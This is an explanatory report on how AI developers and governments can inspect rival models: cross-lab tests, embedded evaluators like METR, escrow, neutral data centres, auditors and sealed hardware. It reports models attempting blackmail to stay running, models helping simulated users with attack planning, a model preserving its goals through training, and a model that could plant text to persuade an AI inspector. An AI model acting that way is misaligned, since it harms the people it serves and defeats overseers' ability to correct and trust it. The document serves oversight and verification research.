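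In the 2025 exercise, each company ran its internal safety tests on models the other had already released. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) says it ran all its tests of Claude through a public API, which customers' programs use to send inputs to a model and receive its outputs. This was black-box access, but both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests. For example, a filter that blocks dangerous requests would prevent a tester from seeing how the model itself responds to them.

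In one test directly relevant to agents that negotiate, OpenAI hid a password or phrase in a model's instructions and then tried repeatedly to extract it, much as a seller might try to extract a buyer's price limit. Both Claude models scored perfectly on the password version, as did o3, and matched or slightly beat OpenAI's reasoning models on a harder version. But in one example OpenAI published, Opus 4 recognized the trick and decided to reveal nothing, then gave away the password while explaining its decision.

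The other results were mixed. Claude did well when a user tried to override its standing instructions, but OpenAI's reasoning models were generally better at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training). On factual questions without search tools, the Claude models declined to answer as much as 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini declined less often and made more false statements. PhosAgro might prefer a seller's agent that declines to state its stock over one that guesses. But these tests measured errors, and an agent that rarely makes them could still lie when lying benefits its principal.

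*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* summarizes Anthropic's report on its half of the exercise, which tested how OpenAI's models and its own behave in situations that invite harmful behavior. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more likely than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users plan terrorist attacks or develop biological weapons. Every model, including Anthropic's own, would attempt blackmail to stay in operation when a staged scenario gave it a strong incentive and a clear opportunity.

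When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, Anthropic rated o3 as better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most measures, and OpenAI reported tests in which Claude did better than OpenAI's models. Both companies published results that favored the other, which makes it less likely that either ran the tests mainly to embarrass its rival. However, each company decided what to publish about the other.

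Part of Anthropic's testing came close to one AI system inspecting another. Agents built on Claude generated thousands of simulated interactions with the models, and an investigator agent examined each model in 50 investigations of about 100 turns each. Finding nothing in 50 independent investigations rules out only problems that would appear in more than about 6% of such investigations. Anthropic, one of the two rivals, ran the agents, which saw only the outputs of OpenAI's models. It also relied heavily on Claude to summarize and score the results, which may have biased them.

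The limits on access made the results harder to compare. Some of Anthropic's tests used prefill, which lets the tester write the beginning of the model's answer, but OpenAI's API did not offer this feature to outsiders. Anthropic acknowledged that its set-up might have disadvantaged OpenAI's models, especially in tasks that involved external tools, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Companies also tend to test for faults they have already found in their own systems. In one test, OpenAI replayed conversations that its human testers had developed to trick particular models, and these may have missed weaknesses in Claude.

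Neither company opened its weights, its models' internal activity, its training data or its unreleased models to the other. OpenAI had shown more of o3 to assessors who were not competitors. OpenAI says in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside assessors received early checkpoints (versions saved during development) as well as the final candidates for release. It lists the American and British government AI institutes and three independent evaluators, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. OpenAI described its training data to the public only in broad categories, such as public internet text and material from partners and users. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scores OpenAI 0 for disclosing how it acquires data.

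By the time OpenAI published its findings on August 27, 2025, it had launched GPT-5, which it said was much better in several of the areas tested. Customers were therefore reading Anthropic's assessment of models that OpenAI had begun to replace.

### The agreement that lapsed

*OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, published by the technology news site The Information in September 2026, reported that the two companies had come close to a formal agreement. Wallstreetcn's Chinese summary, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the main terms. Earlier that year the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement to run a series of tests on each other's models for vulnerabilities and possible dangers. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the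 other's data.

The promise to keep no data addresses the fear of distillation, since a company cannot train a model on outputs it has deleted. But the reported terms give neither company a way to check the other's computers, so each would have relied on trust and the threat of a lawsuit. Deletion could also weaken the tests. If OpenAI reported a dangerous flaw in Claude and Anthropic disputed it, OpenAI might no longer have the outputs that proved it. A workable contract would need to say which records the tester may keep, and perhaps who else could hold them.

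Because the draft excluded unreleased models, each company could have warned the other about a model only after customers had started using it. The exclusion protected launch plans, which are among the most sensitive things a rival could learn, but it also prevented the companies from catching problems in each other's models before release.

Little is known about why the agreement failed. Ehsan (2026), who writes for an investment site, reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that it reached the contract stage and quotes coverage that it was then "abandoned for unknown reasons". Ehsan suggests that a company would reveal its model's weak points immediately while the safety benefits would be spread widely, and that testers could distill the model. Both are guesses, and the reported terms make them less convincing. A rival can already buy API access and look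 for weak points, and the companies had written the promise about data into the draft. Antitrust risk is another possible reason, but also a guess.

Ehsan's other explanation is legal liability. Elon Musk, who proposed a similar scheme at the All-In Summit, a technology conference, said that if a company released a model after a rival had warned about it, "the liability in that case would be enormous". This would help cross-testing work, because a warning would matter even if the rival couldn't block the release, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason not to invite warnings. Ehsan argues that the first company to join would accumulate a written record of known risks while its competitors avoided one, and that only a rule that applied to every company would remove this disadvantage.

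Liability cannot be the whole explanation, because a neutral evaluator's warning would create the same kind of record, and both companies have since given neutral evaluators access. Unlike a neutral evaluator, a rival could gain from delaying a competitor's product, so it has a reason to exaggerate a problem, and the accused company would have to respond in writing to every warning.

The two companies have given no public sign of reviving the agreement. Claims Journal's account of OpenAI's safety talks with Anthropic and Google mentions no testing of one another's models. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months", according to Ehsan. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do share information about outsiders' attempts to distill their models, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports. This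 requires them to reveal much less about their models than cross-testing would.

### Evaluators inside the companies

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, began by reading Anthropic's documents and has since worked in the company's offices. For METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, Anthropic provided existing internal materials (some unredacted), written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). METR could therefore ask about things it could not have learned through an API, but it depended on what Anthropic's staff chose to show and tell it.

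In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered an outside team desks, access badges and access to the company's training and safety procedures, according to *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026). The team could publish its key findings without editorial control by Anthropic and disclose what access it had been refused. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman expressed support within hours.

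Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It also works with the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

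Anthropic says it does not publish the evidence because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. An evaluator who sees this material in confidence can publish a conclusion about it. Embedded evaluators thus serve the same purpose as the information barrier in a warhead inspection, which reveals a result but not the measurements behind it. Unlike the barrier, however, evaluators may remember the sensitive details.

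OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had described outside assessments mainly as a way to confirm the company's safety claims and find blind spots. Embedded teams can also see how a company reaches its decisions.

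Most trading partners would need less than this access, but a team that had it could in principle confirm facts a partner cares about, such as whether the developer rewarded its model for misleading customers.

### The dispute over publication

The companies and evaluators had to negotiate these terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), published two days before Anthropic's announcement, cites two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Both companies had publicly promised editorial independence the month before. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff would take proprietary information to rivals.

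One of Reuters' sources described two precautions under discussion. Company employees might watch the embedded teams work, and evaluators might be barred from working at two companies at once. An observer could stop an evaluator from photographing a screen, but could also discourage staff from speaking frankly. The ban would slow the spread of know-how but make it harder for evaluators to compare companies' practices. METR is now embedded at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any such ban can apply only to individuals, and METR would have to keep its teams from sharing what they learn.

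A different source told Reuters that the evidence needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what a company considers crucial intellectual property, leading to arguments and redactions. Training rewards are a likely example. A competitor could copy them, and an evaluator needs them to judge whether training taught a model to hide its mistakes. When the evaluator needs the same fact the developer must protect, no filter can fully satisfy both. The evaluator can sometimes publish a judgment about the rewards without describing them, but readers then have to trust that judgment.

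In its October 20, 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. But it called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

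*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a gap between Anthropic's public and private accounts of how much AI had sped up its research. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was large but less than double. In the private version of its report, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and judged this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

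In both cases the public version was more reassuring than the private one. A rival who read only the public version would have been too confident in Anthropic's monitoring. Two examples cannot establish how often such gaps occur, and an evaluator has more reason to mention a gap than a match. But the examples do show that deeper access can change an inspector's conclusions, and that a redacted report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true.

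### Access that a company can withdraw

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges doubts that METR would meet the independence rules for accountants.

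METR's October review is some evidence against the charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to criticize it. METR's staff shortage may also ease, since it reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. The objection about authority remains, because an evaluator that expects to lose its access after a harsh report has a reason to soften its findings, and outsiders would have trouble detecting this.

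Government testers have also faced limits. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) described reports in September that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from the two companies. It was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The institute still had some access, and in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) it reported on tests of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. But a company that decides case by case which models to submit can withhold the one an inspector would most want to see.

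Every evaluator that holds confidential material is another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. At Anthropic, METR's team uses company equipment. This may reduce the risk of theft if confidential files stay on Anthropic's machines, but it also lets Anthropic see more of what the inspectors are doing.

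On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the voluntary White House accord the companies signed in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies may choose their auditors before they know the standards. The deadline also does not settle how much the auditors may see.

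### Models that anyone can inspect

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run them. This gives rivals white-box access without having to ask, and they can repeat a test as often as they like without the developer learning what they tested. Whoever runs the model also sees all of its written reasoning, which the developer cannot replace with a summary. OpenAI lists access to the full reasoning as a feature of its open-weight models.

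In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), Apollo Research reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its actions during training will affect future models. The model appeared to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, and Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. A wary rival would want to know about this tendency. Apollo, a Western evaluator, could examine the model without either government agreeing to an inspection, even though American agencies had accused Z.AI of copying American models.

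Open weights still leave two of the gaps that an inspector faces with a closed model. The weights do not include the training data, so an inspector can see that GLM-5.3 reasons this way but may not be able to find out what in its training caused this. An inspector also cannot tell from published weights which model a company is running. If Pharcos said its agent ran on GLM-5.3, PhosAgro could download the public model and study it, but Pharcos might have retrained its own copy to bargain harder or told it to conceal shortages. PhosAgro could compare the agent's answers with the public model's, but different instructions would make the answers differ even if the weights were identical.

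Publishing a model's weights also creates risks that inspection agreements do not. Amodei argues that developers of open-weight models lose the ability to revoke access, update safeguards or prevent misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). OpenAI warns that attackers can retrain such models to comply with dangerous requests. Supporters answer that open weights keep any single company from controlling who uses AI, and critics of the closed developers point out that those companies stand to benefit from restrictions on open competitors. Open weights would also let a seller rehearse offers on the buyer's model, although without the buyer's instructions the seller would learn only how the model generally behaves.

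A developer that has published its model's weights no longer risks an inspector leaking them. Open-weight models therefore show what inspectors can do when weights are public, but little about how to inspect a model whose owner still wants to protect it.

### How the terms compare

| Who got access | What they could examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Each other's released models, through an API, with some outside safeguards relaxed | Each published its findings |
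| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 draft | Each other's commercial models, through an API | Legally binding, with no data kept; abandoned |
| Outside assessors of o3, 2025 | Early checkpoints and final candidates for release | OpenAI reported their findings where it considered this possible and relevant |
| METR at Anthropic, 2025 | Internal materials, written answers, interviews | METR published a review that drew on private evidence |
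| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Internal tools and procedures, with access close to an employee's | METR publishes; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Four assessors at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope | They publish; OpenAI can redact and ask for delays |
| Anyone, for open-weight models | Weights, internal activity and full reasoning | The developer cannot withdraw access |

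Rivals got the shallowest access in the table, as one would expect if developers fear copying more than criticism. But both rows about rivals concern the same two American companies, and there is no public record that either asked for the other's weights and was refused. They may have stopped at API access because it was enough for the tests they planned. One completed exercise is enough to show that competitors can test each other's released models without a neutral party, but not how often they would agree to this or whether a company with worse models would have volunteered.

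The companies granted deeper access during a short period of unusual pressure. Amodei made his offer in the week when a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had prompted calls for government action, and Ough suggests that embedding evaluators might keep legislators from imposing rules. If so, the companies may grant less access when the pressure falls. Ough recalls that OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" safety team in 2023 and dissolved it within a year. By early December 2026, the embedded teams had worked for less than two months, too short a time to learn whether a company would keep its promise after a report that seriously damaged its business.

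## Proposals for escrow and neutral inspectors

Anthropic and OpenAI can withdraw the access they have given embedded evaluators. Escrow would make an outsider's access harder to withdraw. In escrow, the owner leaves an asset with a neutral party, which may use or release it only on agreed terms. Software companies already use escrow, though for a different purpose.

### How software escrow works

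A company that runs its payroll on a supplier's program is in trouble if the supplier goes bankrupt, because programmers need the source code, the program's readable text, to repair it, and the supplier keeps that text secret. Baldia's *Software Source Code Escrow Agreements* describes the usual solution, a contract among three parties. The supplier deposits the source code and the instructions for building the program with an escrow agent, who gives them to the customer only after certain events, such as the supplier's bankruptcy or a serious failure to maintain the product.

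To obtain the code, the customer tells the agent that one of these events has happened. The agent notifies the supplier, usually within five business days, and the supplier typically has 30 days to object. If the supplier objects, the agent keeps the code until it receives other instructions from both sides, an arbitrator or a court.

The customer also needs to know that the deposit is genuine. VITA's *Guidance on Source Code Escrow and Escrow Agreements* (2025), written for public bodies in Virginia, includes a model contract under which the agent builds the program from the deposited code and compares it with the copy the customer runs. VITA puts the cost of an escrow agreement at roughly $1,000 to $2,000 a year.

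Unlike a source-code escrow agent, an agent holding an AI model for inspection should never release the deposit, because the rival awaiting the results might copy it. Instead, the agent has to test the model, which requires expensive chips and people who know how to look for dishonesty. The deposit is also more attractive to thieves, because anyone with suitable computers can run stolen weights, whereas payroll source code is mainly useful to customers who already depend on the program.

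Baldia notes that escrow agents typically resist any liability for releasing source code. A developer that had spent $200 million training a model would hardly accept those terms, but an agent that charges a few thousand dollars a year could not compensate the developer for a leak.

### One arrangement, step by step

The arrangement below combines parts drawn mostly from published proposals, none of which contains the whole arrangement. Suppose PhosAgro's and Pharcos's agents run on models from rival developers, and each firm wants to know whether the other's agent lies in negotiations.

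1. Each side publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its agent. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, changing a single weight gives a different one, and nobody can work back from the code to the weights. At this step the sides have to trust only the mathematics. Short instructions are riskier than weights, because a rival can fingerprint its guesses and look for a match. If only a price limit between 1 and 100 were unknown, 100 guesses would reveal it. PhosAgro should therefore replace the limit with a blank that accepts only a number. It can then change the limit later without changing the fingerprint.
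2. Both sides deposit copies with the neutral party, which checks them against the fingerprints. The deposit has to include the instructions and software as well as the weights. Both developers and both firms must now trust the neutral party with almost everything they want to protect, and all of it could leak.
3. Both sides approve the test program. Each side must trust its own engineers to notice any hidden code that copies the weights. The program reveals what each side is worried about. It could also help a developer train its agent to pass, which is why the fingerprints come first. The neutral party can keep the actual questions secret and choose them at random.
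4. The neutral party runs the program, for example by putting each agent through 300 simulated sales and comparing its statements with the facts. *TRUCE* (2024) describes a similar set-up for testing language models, in which a third party receives both the model and the questions and can see both. Its staff could copy either one, so both sides rely on their discretion.
5. The neutral party tells both sides at the same moment whether both agents passed. The sides must trust it to report honestly. A yes or no is far too little information to contain any weights. But if the answer is no, a side that has already tested its own agent can work out that the other one failed.
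6. The neutral party deletes the copies. Both sides must take its word for this, because nobody can prove that no other copy exists. If they later dispute the result, they can deposit the same files again, and the fingerprints will show whether anything has changed.
7. When the agents meet, each proves that it matches its fingerprint. For a related problem, *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) suggests that the cloud company hosting a model could compare the fingerprints. Both sides would then have to trust the cloud company too, and it would see how heavily each model was used. The method fails if a developer runs the model on its own machines. Attestation might fill that gap, but it has weaknesses of its own.

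Joint approval has worked on a small scale. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial that the privacy organization OpenMined ran with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. Each side could approve or deny every computation. The trial kept Anthropic's weights and the institute's biology questions private, using sealed hardware instead of a neutral party's staff.

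The first six steps might take weeks, but the firms need to do them only once for each version of an agent. Only the last step has to happen during a deal. If that proves too hard, a later check might still deter cheating. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that fingerprints all the data entering and leaving a data center, so that the owner can later be asked to show which declared work produced it. A firm that had swapped its agent would then risk discovery after the sale. The device exists only as a schematic design.

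### A data center both sides trust

The neutral party needs somewhere to run the tests. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a "mutually trusted data center", where neither the model nor the test questions can leak and the developer cannot fake the results. The United States and China might build one in a neutral country, limit how much data can leave it and employ staff who live on site with little outside contact. Inspectors there could retrain a model or study its internal activity, which would be complicated to allow inside sealed hardware.

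In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated the idea's feasibility as "medium" and estimated that it would take one to six years. The chips are a major obstacle because several companies contribute to each AI chip and its memory, and either state might fear that the other had persuaded one of them to build in a hidden weakness. Processors with published designs exist, but they are far slower than the best AI chips. Agreeing on hardware could take years of joint work, although Scher and Thiergart think several layers of ordinary security might be enough even with chips that neither side fully trusts.

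They also warn that it may be hard to ensure the right model is being tested, so the two sides would still need model fingerprints. A secure building also does not improve the tests themselves. Scher and Thiergart expect securing the tests to be a fairly narrow technical problem, but they expect that making the tests measure the right thing will take long scientific work.

They are more optimistic about what could be done quickly if states accepted more intrusion. Inspectors could already read code on site without new technology. The state being inspected could require them to stay there and restrict their contact with home until their knowledge was out of date, which might take a few months to a couple of years if AI progress is fast.

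### Independent auditors

Brundage and colleagues rely more on accredited private auditors, both companies and nonprofits, than on a physical site. They also want a separate body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They define four levels of assurance, with very rough costs and with dates that they forecast in January 2026.

| Level | Length and access | Cost | Expected to be feasible |
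|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; black-box access and some internal information | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| 2 | Months; grey-box access, internal documents and interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Several years; white-box access to all models | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
| 4 | Continuous; adds unannounced inspections and checks for tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

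At level 1, auditors mostly take the company's word. Level 3 should catch most concealment, but Brundage and colleagues say that a very skeptical party would not rely on it when the stakes are very high. Only level 4, which they call "treaty-grade", assumes that a company with ample resources is actively trying to deceive the auditors. They envision using it for agreements between the United States and China. Rivals tend to be very skeptical, so they would need level 4 for their most important promises, and it is the level furthest from being ready.

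An ordinary sale needs less assurance, but even a level 1 audit would cost about as much as the entire reagent deal in Moscow. It would make sense only if a developer could show the result to many customers. The audit would also have to test for honesty in trade, whereas these audits cover safety and security.

To protect secrets, Brundage and colleagues borrow a practice from company mergers. Before a merger, a "clean team" often examines confidential information and stays out of decisions that the information could influence. Merging companies are sometimes competitors, so this is an established way for rivals to open their files to each other. It works partly because both companies expect to gain from the merger. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that an AI system could analyze or summarize material too sensitive to show even to auditors.

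### Total research transparency

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, would remove most of the secrecy and so most of the need for a trusted intermediary. Its Plan A, released in mid-2026, is a deal in which the United States and China jointly regulate advanced AI. The group considers four ways for each country to see enough of the other's work:

- Under total research transparency, the public can see nearly all AI research, including code and experiments. Weights and some of the training data stay hidden. The group guesses that about 67% of new methods would leak to secret projects.
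- Under filtered transparency, researchers work inside a guarded site alongside American and Chinese auditors, and only approved reports come out. Researchers can still go home, and the estimated leak is 47%.
- Under algorithmic security, researchers and auditors stay inside and can send out almost nothing. The estimated leak is 14%.
- Under a shutdown, both countries ban large-scale AI research, so there is little left to inspect.

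The group says its members are not security experts, and the percentages are very rough. Still, the figures suggest that filtering documents accomplishes less than one might expect, because researchers carry methods out in their heads. The group prefers the first option. It accepts that methods will leak, and argues that governments and companies will make better decisions if outsiders can criticize their safety arguments.

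Even under total transparency, the weights would be kept from everyone, including the developer's own researchers. One safeguard is to limit the data leaving a research site to about one megabyte per second. At that rate, a two-terabyte weights file would take about 23 days to leave the site, even if no other data were being sent.

Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, likes the idea of full transparency but calls it "a very tall order" because companies would have to give up extremely valuable intellectual property and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She thinks a more limited system based on outside auditors is the most likely result. Cotra works at METR, which evaluates AI models, so she has little professional reason to rank auditing below full transparency.

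Her doubts about auditing come from a METR study of the risk that AI companies lose control of their systems. METR had to show in advance how each question related to that risk. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form people cannot read, but it could not ask for a detailed description of how the company trained the model. Companies could also redact their answers, and for months only a few people at METR could discuss all the material. When they could finally talk to others, new considerations came up.

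Escrow has this problem too, because a fixed yes-or-no question protects secrets well but cannot uncover an issue that neither side thought to ask about. With total transparency, a rival's researchers could follow up on anything that looked odd, and Cotra thinks they may have the best expertise and incentives to do so. They could find out, for instance, whether a developer had rewarded its model for misleading buyers, but not what Pharcos had told its own agent, because the plan keeps customers' data private.

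### One vault for everyone's weights

A neutral party that held several developers' models would be an especially attractive target for theft, because a foreign intelligence service that now has to break into each company separately could steal them all from one place.

Splitting custody would reduce this risk. A developer can encrypt its weights and divide the key between two holders, so that neither part is useful alone. If a thief had a 5% chance of breaking into each holder, and the attempts were independent, the chance of getting the whole key would be 0.25%. But the holders have to combine their parts to run a test, which puts the complete model in one place again, so split custody protects a stored model much better than one under test.

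Scher and Thiergart suggest splitting a model to keep track of its copies. Most of the model could run anywhere, but a small part, perhaps a single layer, would run only in a monitored data center. They consider this speculative, partly because the monitored part would have to be very hard to reproduce.

The two sides could also test each model on its owner's premises instead of keeping the models in a central vault. This removes the most tempting target for attackers, but the owner could then interfere with the test.

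### Neutrality between Washington and Beijing

Two companies might agree on a Swiss firm to hold their models. The American and Chinese governments would have more trouble agreeing, since each could suspect the other of bribing, hacking or pressuring any third party.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the two states divide control of a small "trusted cluster" of computers. The inspecting state supplies, guards and operates the computers, so it can rely on the results. The inspected state controls the room around them. It blocks radio signals, checks operators as they leave and lets out only the expected amount of data. It does not have to trust the chips as long as it trusts the room's security. Mutual inspection would need two such rooms, with the roles reversed in the second.

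Someone could still bribe the guards, but developers already run that risk in their own data centers. Baker and colleagues say that trusted clusters still need to be built. *If you can't trust then verify* supports their reliance on physical control. It argues that adversaries can agree to physical inspection, whereas the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design both could trust, despite decades of talks.

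*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, instead proposes a joint technical body that passes everything it receives or produces to both governments. Each government then checks compliance for itself, with help from its intelligence services, so neither has to accept the body's conclusions. But this arrangement lacks the filter on what each side learns that makes escrow attractive. It is better suited to an agreement to stop developing the most dangerous systems, under which a rival may not use much of what it learns, than to one between rivals who keep competing.

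*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* warns that if rivals develop inspection tools together, one side could secretly insert a "verification backdoor" and later use it to fake compliance. Intelligence agencies have similarly tried to weaken encryption standards from within, and cryptographers' best defense has been openness. The widely used AES standard came out of a public competition in which experts around the world could attack every candidate. Openness would work less well for a test of honesty, because a developer could train its agent on the published test.

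Some proposals are less neutral than they sound. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* calls for a neutral standards body whose authorized auditors would test both American and Chinese models. To enforce this for open models, it suggests that the United States require hosting companies to check that foreign models have passed American safety certifications. Beijing would probably see that requirement as American regulation.

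Political conditions are not yet right for escrow or neutral inspectors. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* advises against treating the current talks as an arms control negotiation. It says even a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines is too much to expect in the next phase.

### Captured or partisan evaluators

In the United States, people disagree about which evaluators count as independent. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. Critics have also criticized people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk. One complaint concerns METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A lead investigator is married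 to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation.

METR replies that Christiano joined after the investigation ended and that METR takes no funding from leading developers. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at a leading developer are well suited to testing its models.

These complaints concern opposite errors. An evaluator too close to a company might go easy on it, while one committed to a cause might be too harsh. Rules about money address only the first error. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in a company they audit and require a waiting period for people moving between companies and auditors. They also want auditors to avoid depending on any one client. Other fields typically limit one client's share of an auditor's annual fees to 10% or 15%. An auditor that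 worked only for six AI developers, all paying the same, would get about 17% from each and exceed both limits. Brundage and colleagues therefore want someone other than the audited company to pay, and hoped for progress on this by the end of 2026.

Bringing in other firms would widen the choice of inspectors. Curi mentions Booz Allen, which already evaluates AI systems for clients. But it is also a defense contractor, so it would be poorly suited to inspecting Chinese models.

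Rivals could instead accept that evaluators have loyalties and let each side appoint one. A hostile evaluator can block an honest system if both must approve it, and a friendly evaluator can pass a dishonest system if one approval is enough. Arbitration panels often address this problem by having the two appointees choose a third member. A fixed test program also helps, because it leaves less to the evaluators' judgment and lets another team repeat the test on the same files.

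In September 2026 Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, without a neutral party. Some people told Curi this was unlikely because the developers compete so fiercely.

### An AI inspector built by both sides

These proposals are designed for people, or programs that people have approved, to check a developer or a state. None is meant for AI agents that inspect each other before a deal. The closest to that is Scher and Thiergart's "Evaluations Bot", an AI system that two countries would build together to test each other's models.

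The bot would work inside a mutually trusted data center. It could try many ways to make a model misbehave, adapt to the model's answers, and retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities. It would report only a result that was safe to share. Because both countries had helped build the bot, each could have some confidence that it was competent and had no hidden way to leak secrets.

The bot would act for both sides, whereas PhosAgro's agent acts only for PhosAgro and would gain by discovering the seller's lowest price. PhosAgro and Pharcos could not afford to build a bot for one sale, but they might rent one that both of their developers had examined.

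Scher and Thiergart caution that a model capable enough to do this work may not be trustworthy, and that it would need to resist jailbreaks better than models did at the time. Because the bot has to read the inspected model's answers, that model would have a direct way to attack it. A dishonest developer could train its model to include text in those answers that persuades the bot to pass the model.

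## Engineering tests of sealed hardware and cryptographic proof

Every form of escrow relies on people who could copy what they hold or misreport what they find. Engineers have tried to give the job to a machine instead. The main reason, according to *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026), is that both sides can read an inspection program in full before it runs and confirm that it keeps only the agreed result, which they cannot do with a human inspector's memory.

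A sealed machine has to protect the developer's weights and code as well as the evaluator's test questions, because a developer that has seen the questions can train its model to pass. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this two-sided protection "mutual privacy". Ordinary tests protect only one side. If the evaluator sends its questions through an API, the developer can read them, and if the developer hands over the weights, the evaluator can copy them.

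Questions can also leak by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of about half of 31 models. When rivals inspect each other, each is both a developer and an evaluator, so each has both kinds of secret.

### How a trusted execution environment works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a sealed part of a processor that encrypts its contents, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read them. Two parties who distrust each other can use one as follows, according to Trask and colleagues:

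1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When somebody starts the TEE, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the TEE holds in memory. It destroys the key when the TEE stops.
3. As each layer of software loads, the layer before it computes its fingerprint. The chip signs the full set of fingerprints, and this signed statement is the attestation.
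4. Each side checks the attestation for itself. It supplies a random number that has to appear in the statement, so nobody can reuse an old one. It then compares the fingerprints with those it gets by building the same software from published source code.
5. If everything matches, each side sends its secrets through an encrypted channel that ends inside the TEE.
6. Once both sides have approved the computation, the software runs it, releases the result to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

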